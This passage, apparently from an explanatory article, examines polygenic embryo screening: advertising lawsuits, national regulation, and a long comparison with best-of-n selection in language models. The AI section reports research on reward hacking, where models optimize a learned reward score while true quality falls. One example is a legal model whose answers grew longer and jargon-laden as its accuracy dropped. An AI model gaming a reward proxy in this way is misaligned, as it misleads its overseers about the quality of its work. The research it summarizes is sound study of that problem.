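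According to Simplify, one of the disputed messages was that Nucleus could accurately identify which embryo would grow up to have the highest IQ. The company's own figures contradict this. If its score explains 19 percent of the variance among siblings and siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, the higher-scoring of two embryos would have the higher IQ about 64 percent of the time. With five embryos, the top-scoring one would have the highest IQ a little under 40 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random pick.

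Customers can also sue, but the recent court cases over embryo testing concern chromosome tests, not polygenic scores:

- In *Anderson et al v Genomic Prediction Inc et al complaint*, three customers accuse Genomic Prediction of advertising its chromosome test deceptively.
- A federal judge in California dismissed a suit by two women against an embryo-testing company because their claims were not specific enough, according to Mealey's' *False Advertising Suit Against IVF Embryo-Testing Company Dismissed* (2025).
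- In Illinois, a federal judge let most of the claims against another testing company, Reproductive Genetic Innovations, go ahead, as Bloomberg Tax's *Fertility Patient Advances Bulk of Genetic Testing False-Ad Suit* (2026) reports.
- A clinic chain won in Colorado because none of the patients claimed that their own tests had been inaccurate or had caused a miscarriage or failed pregnancy, according to Law360's *Fertility Chain Beats Suit Alleging Bogus Embryo Test Claims*.

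The Colorado reasoning would be a serious obstacle for anyone who sued over a polygenic score. A chromosome test classifies an embryo as normal or abnormal, and a second test can prove it wrong. But a predicted risk of 9 percent is compatible with a child who gets the disease and with one who doesn't, so a single family could hardly ever show that its own result was inaccurate. A claim about the advertising as a whole would be easier to prove, and the law firm ClassLawDC is already looking for clients to bring one. Its *Nucleus and Orchid Embryo Testing Investigation* states that the firm is examining both companies' accuracy claims, though the page is marketing and not a finding against either company.

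### Britain and other countries

British clinics may test embryos only for purposes the law allows, mainly to avoid serious genetic conditions. Britain's fertility regulator has formally judged selection by polygenic scores unlawful. Ishii gives two reasons: the practice does not meet the legal criteria for embryo testing, and scientific evidence does not currently support it.

The rule may be hard to enforce because the scoring doesn't have to take place in Britain. Herasight can work from ordinary chromosome-test data. A couple who obtained those data from their clinic could in principle send them to the United States with their own DNA, then ask the clinic to transfer a particular embryo without saying why. Couples with enough money could also have the whole treatment abroad.

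Ishii reviewed the rules in ten countries with large fertility industries. Most of these rules do not mention polygenic scores, so the last column of the table gives Ishii's interpretation.

| Country | IVF cycles in 2019 | Main permitted uses of embryo testing | Polygenic screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 182,187 | No legal limit | Allowed |
| Russia | 157,132 | Hereditary disease | Perhaps allowed for disease |
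| China | 1,121,510 | Single-gene, chromosomal and sex-linked disease, birth defects | Probably not allowed |
| Japan | 455,499 | Serious hereditary disease, chromosome problems that prevent a birth | Probably not allowed |
| Spain | 129,238 | Serious, untreatable early-onset hereditary disease | Probably not allowed |
| France | 117,572 | Severe, incurable disease | Probably not allowed |
| Germany | 107,136 | Serious genetic illness, risk of stillbirth or miscarriage | Probably not allowed |
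| Italy | 84,890 | Severe genetic disease | Probably not allowed |
| Australia | 79,565 | Severe genetic conditions | Probably not allowed |
| United Kingdom | 68,341 | Serious genetic or chromosomal conditions | Unlawful |

The eight countries where the practice is unlawful or probably not allowed accounted for about 86 percent of the IVF cycles in the table. Japan's limits come from its society of obstetricians and gynecologists, not from a statute.

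Ishii wants regulators to warn parents now and consider a ban, but might eventually allow cautious use against serious late-onset diseases. Bans on embryo testing have not always lasted. Germany and Italy once banned all genetic testing of embryos, then allowed it for serious genetic disease after public debate or court rulings. Companies are expanding into other markets. Nucleus announced joint ventures in India and the Middle East in March 2026, although India already restricts some uses of embryo testing.

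## How does this compare with other machine-learning systems that optimize a proxy?

Parents who transfer the embryo with the best score are using best-of-n selection, which means producing n candidates, scoring each one and keeping the one with the top score. AI developers use the same procedure to improve a chatbot's answers. The language model writes n answers to a question, and a second model, called a reward model, scores them. Developers train the reward model on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the reward model a "reranker" here because it reorders the answers without changing the language model that wrote them.

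Embryo selection and best-of-n selection with language models both use a learned model's score as a proxy because the target is too slow or expensive to measure for every candidate. The theory of best-of-n selection comes mostly from language-model research, so applying it to embryos is an inference from the shared procedure.

### How strong is the selection?

Researchers measure selection pressure by how much the chosen candidates differ from random ones. Suppose we rank all the embryos a couple could produce by score, and let u be an embryo's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The best of n embryos is nuⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as a random embryo to come from around position u. With five embryos, that is 5 times as likely at the very top and about 0.3 times as likely in the middle. The standard measure, the KL divergence, is the average natural logarithm of this ratio among the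 chosen embryos:

KL = ∫₀¹ nuⁿ⁻¹ ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The value is measured in nats, and zero means that the choice is no different from a random one. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) treats the formula as an upper bound. The formula is exact if no two candidates tie, and two embryos hardly ever have identical polygenic scores.

| Candidates | Selection pressure (nats) | Average score of the best, in standard deviations above the mean |
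|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 1.87 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 4.3 |

Experiments on language models have gone as far as the last row. Few couples get beyond the third.

### When more selection keeps helping

Let X be the score and Y the child's trait, each measured in standard deviations among the embryos a couple could produce. If both follow a bell curve jointly, with a correlation of ρ, then:

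Y = ρX + e

Here e is everything that affects the trait but is independent of the score. Choosing by X leaves the average of e at zero, so the highest-scoring of n embryos has an average trait value of ρ × i_n, where i_n is in the last column of the table. If ρ is positive, the average trait keeps rising with n, but only by a fraction ρ of the rise in the score. With ρ = 0.3, choosing among ten embryos raises the score by 1.54 standard deviations and the trait by 0.46. With 1,000 embryos, they would rise by 3.24 and 0.97. The formula for expected gain is the same result in different units.

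A proxy can therefore be quite inaccurate and still do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overestimates every candidate by the same amount. It is badly calibrated but ranks the candidates perfectly. Similarly, if ancestry shifts the polygenic scores of all of a couple's embryos equally, the embryos' ranking does not change.

### When the target starts to fall

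With language models, the target often does fall eventually. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), working at OpenAI, made the first careful measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then chose answers by a small model's score and scored those answers with the large model.

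As n grew, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that this formula fitted the true reward R well:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the selection pressure, and α and β depend on the reward model. The reward peaks at d = α/(2β). The formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so true quality declined more slowly.

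The formula implies that choosing among a few answers brings most of the benefit. If the peak were at n = 1,000 answers, choosing the best of five would bring 60 percent of the maximum gain, and choosing the best of ten would bring 74 percent.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) later explained this shape with a proof in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They showed that under best-of-n selection, the average true reward changes direction at most once as the number of candidates grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The pattern depends on how true quality varies with the proxy's ranking. More candidates always help if quality rises all the way to the top of the ranking, but if it drops among the highest-ranked candidates, adding more can help at first and then do harm.

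Suppose a score is a good guide except among the top 1 percent of candidates, where it is badly misleading. The highest-scoring candidate comes from that group about 5 percent of the time when there are five candidates, about 10 percent when there are ten, and almost always when there are 1,000. A couple with ten embryos would rarely encounter the problem.

The effect of selection also depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a proxy as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, selection merely achieves less than the proxy suggests. If very large errors are much more common than a bell curve predicts, and also more common than very large true values, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top candidates, because an extreme score then usually results from an extreme error.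 Polygenic scores should be close to the first case because they add up thousands of small effects, each with a small error, and the sum of many small errors tends to follow a bell curve. Alzheimer's disease is an exception, since a single misread variant can change the score a great deal.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates the peak to the amount of training data. The paper repeats the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 answers per question. The peak true reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each further improvement required many times more data. The pattern held even when about a third of the comparisons were wrong.

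Aouad and colleagues liken the process to using noisy comparisons to choose among random draws from a bell curve, which is nearly the standard model of embryo selection. They also prove that, in their model, K nats of selection pressure can raise the target by at most √(2K) standard deviations, however good the proxy is. For five candidates, the limit is 1.27 standard deviations, and choosing by a perfect proxy would achieve 1.16.

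*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, gives a rule of thumb that accuracy levels off or falls beyond about 64 to 256 answers. A couple choosing among five or ten embryos has far fewer options than that, although the threshold for a polygenic score could differ.

Having few embryos protects parents from a score that fails only among the highest values, but not from one that makes the outcome worse from the start, which is Khalaf and colleagues' fourth pattern. It also doesn't prevent side effects on other traits, which begin with the second embryo and grow in proportion to the gain. If the harm outweighs the benefit for a particular family, it does so whether they choose among two embryos or many.

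### Why the winner disappoints

Even when selection works, the chosen option usually turns out worse than predicted. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even if no estimate is biased. Suppose three investments are all worth zero, and an analyst's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so anyone who picks that investment and believes the estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 such investments, the average disappointment would be about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

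The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the analyst then often picks the best one. But it shrinks more slowly as the options move apart than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to: “The Optimizer's Curse”* (2007) raises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for true values that are one standard deviation of the error apart. In that case, the analyst picks the best option 73 percent of the time.

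The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that choosing the option with the highest estimate is still sensible, even though that estimate is too optimistic. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior expectations, which pulls high estimates down. Technology companies have the same problem when they pick winners from many noisy results. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd (2026) reports that a method of this kind reduced the bias at Meta.

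Polygenic scores already include such a correction. LDpred2 and similar methods shrink each variant's estimated effect toward zero. If their assumptions hold, the prediction for people with a given genome is right on average. This also applies to the top-ranked person, so the highest scorer in a group of unrelated people would not, on average, fall short of the prediction.

The problem returns when the candidates are siblings. The schooling variant described earlier predicts education among strangers, so a correction calibrated on strangers leaves the variant's weight in the score. Among one couple's embryos, that weight adds noise. The embryo with the highest score is more likely than its siblings to carry such variants, so its predicted lead is too large.

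In the British twins described earlier, the direct effect δ for cognitive ability in early adulthood was 0.15, half the population effect β of 0.30. The table compares the gain a company would predict from β with the gain implied by δ.

| Embryos | Predicted gain, using β | Expected gain, using δ | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 IQ points | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

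The predicted gain is twice the expected gain for any number of embryos, but the difference in points grows with each embryo added. This kind of shortfall would be small for most diseases, where δ is close to β.

Multiplying the predicted differences by δ/β, as described earlier, removes the disappointment on average but does not change how embryos rank on a single trait. Smith and Winkler's remedy can change the ranking when some estimates are less certain than others, as could happen if a parent has mixed ancestry and the score is more reliable for some of the couple's embryos than for others.

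### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can undermine it. Its examples come from subjects such as teaching and wind measurement, so applying the four variants to embryo selection is again an inference.

In the **regressional** variant of Goodhart's law, anyone who selects on an imperfect measure selects partly for its errors. This variant fits embryo selection best, and the benign case above is an example of it. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to beat, because Bayesian methods can estimate how much to discount the proxy. Both can be true, because discounting corrects the prediction but does not recover the lost gain. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this is not really Goodhart's law, because the statistical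 relationship between proxy and goal continues to hold. Gao and colleagues likewise show that, if the errors follow a bell curve, this variant alone could not have made their true reward fall.

**Extremal.** Strong selection can reach cases so unusual that the relationship in the training data no longer holds. For example, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and then give high scores to answers far longer than any in its training data. Gao and colleagues think this effect mainly explains the fall they observed.

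This fits embryo selection poorly at present. The best of ten embryos has a score about 1.09 population standard deviations above the parents' average. If the parents' average is typical, about 14 percent of adults score higher than that, so the training data include many people with scores like the selected child's. About 1 percent of adults would score higher than even the best of 1,000 embryos.

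There are two possible exceptions. One is a trait like BMI, which can be too low as well as too high. A lower BMI is healthier for most people but not for those who are already underweight, so a very thin couple who chose the embryo with the lowest BMI score could do harm without leaving the normal range of scores. The other is repeated selection in the laboratory. Ten rounds of choosing among five embryos, if each worked as well as the first, would produce a score about eight standard deviations above average, far beyond anyone in the training data. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2025) argues that natural selection has a similar limit, because overly strong selection on a noisy trait can favor luck over good genes.

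In the **causal** variant, someone intervenes and breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term for interventions, so it doesn't cover polygenic scores that partly reflect family background, even though the score and the child's education then have a shared cause. Under their definitions, choosing among existing candidates while overlooking a shared cause is a worse case of the regressional or extremal variant. Gao and colleagues use the word more loosely and would probably count family background as causal.

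Gene editing would be a clear example. In the earlier example, an embryo chosen for the inactive variant B usually also carries the height variant A. Editing B into an embryo would raise the score by 0.8 millimeters but leave the child's height unchanged. The closest parallel in current practice is a possibility that concerns Ishii. Parents may treat a child differently because of the score, which would alter the relationship between the score and the outcome.

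A correlation between proxy and target is not enough. The conference talk *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* argues that what matters is whether improvements in the proxy bring matching improvements in the target. For embryos, the relevant measure is δ rather than β.

In the **adversarial** case, someone with different goals exploits the proxy. This describes the market much better than it describes embryos, which have no goals and cannot change their DNA to get a better score. Customers cannot observe how well a score works, so they compare advertised benefits, and a company can raise its advertised benefit without improving its score. Nucleus's 14.3-point IQ figure and the inclusion of age in Orchid's accuracy figure for diabetes are examples. Neither requires an intention to deceive, because a larger number helps a company compete either way.

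Martschenko and Trejo quote a sales argument from Steve Hsu, a co-founder of Genomic Prediction, who said people would be interested in a tool that tripled their child's chance of admission to MIT. Tripling a small chance sounds impressive even though the chance remains small.

### Models that are equally good until someone uses them

Goodhart's law concerns what happens when people select on a proxy, but a further problem arises earlier, when developers choose which model to use as the proxy. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on test data. These models may still behave very differently in practice. D'Amour and colleagues found examples in image recognition, language processing, health records and medical genomics.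 In some cases, the models differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

This can happen in polygenic scores with variants A and B. When their correlation is 0.99, a model that puts all the weight on B predicts almost as well as one that puts it all on A, so a small random error in the data could determine which model a company sells. The choice would matter a great deal to a couple from a population where the correlation is only 0.2.

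D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases in which the most accurate model on the training data is the wrong one to use. They cite a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The schooling variant is a similar case, because training on more strangers would only confirm its weight. With A and B, the training data contain too little information to decide between two models, and data from another population would help.

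Their proposed solution is to run stress tests that go beyond accuracy on similar people. They describe three kinds, and genetic research has a counterpart to each:

- **Testing subgroups separately.** Mostafavi and Harpak did this when they compared scores across ages, sexes and social positions.
- **Testing on data from a different source.** Monti and colleagues compared scoring methods across five biobanks.
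- **Changing one part of the input and checking the response.** Sibling comparisons come close to this, because siblings share a home and differ in the DNA they happened to inherit.

D'Amour and colleagues did not make this pairing themselves. A company that reports all three tests rules out more bad models than one that reports a single accuracy figure, but several models could still pass every test and rank a couple's embryos differently.

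### Where the comparison breaks down

Embryo selection is much more like best-of-n selection than reinforcement learning, the other common way to optimize a language model. In reinforcement learning, developers repeatedly adjust the model to produce higher-scoring answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal model this way. Between two early checkpoints, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. By the end of training, the model's answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

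Embryos cannot adapt like this, because chance determines their DNA before anyone scores it. One embryo's score does not make a couple's next embryo more likely to score misleadingly high. The legal model's accuracy fell at a recorded selection pressure of less than 0.01 nats, far below the 0.81 nats for choosing among five embryos. This illustrates Gao and colleagues' warning against using nats to compare different methods of optimization.

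People also make the final choice, whereas software picks a chatbot's answer automatically. Parents can ignore a trivial difference in scores, consider several traits or reject an embryo for a reason the score doesn't cover. Khalaf and colleagues found that language models can give better results when the program picks an answer at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. In one experiment, they made the proxy misleading only for the top 5 percent of 60,000 answers. With more than about 50 candidates, the random rule did about 10 percent better than always taking the highest score. Parents do something similar when they treat close scores as ties and let the embryologist decide. With so few embryos, though, they probably get little protection from a misleading score and give up some of the expected gain.

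Human judgment can also make matters worse. Parents may read too much into a small difference. Each couple also decides what to optimize, so a mistake in how they weigh the traits may never show up in any company's data.

The most important difference is that errors in a polygenic score take much longer to discover. A developer who suspects that a reward model has gone wrong can ask people to judge a new batch of answers within days, then retrain it. Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the best n also needs true quality ratings for a sample of answers. The equivalent for embryos would be data on the adult health of children selected using the score, which will take decades to collect. Unlike a chatbot user, who can ask for another answer, parents cannot repeat the choice once the child is born.
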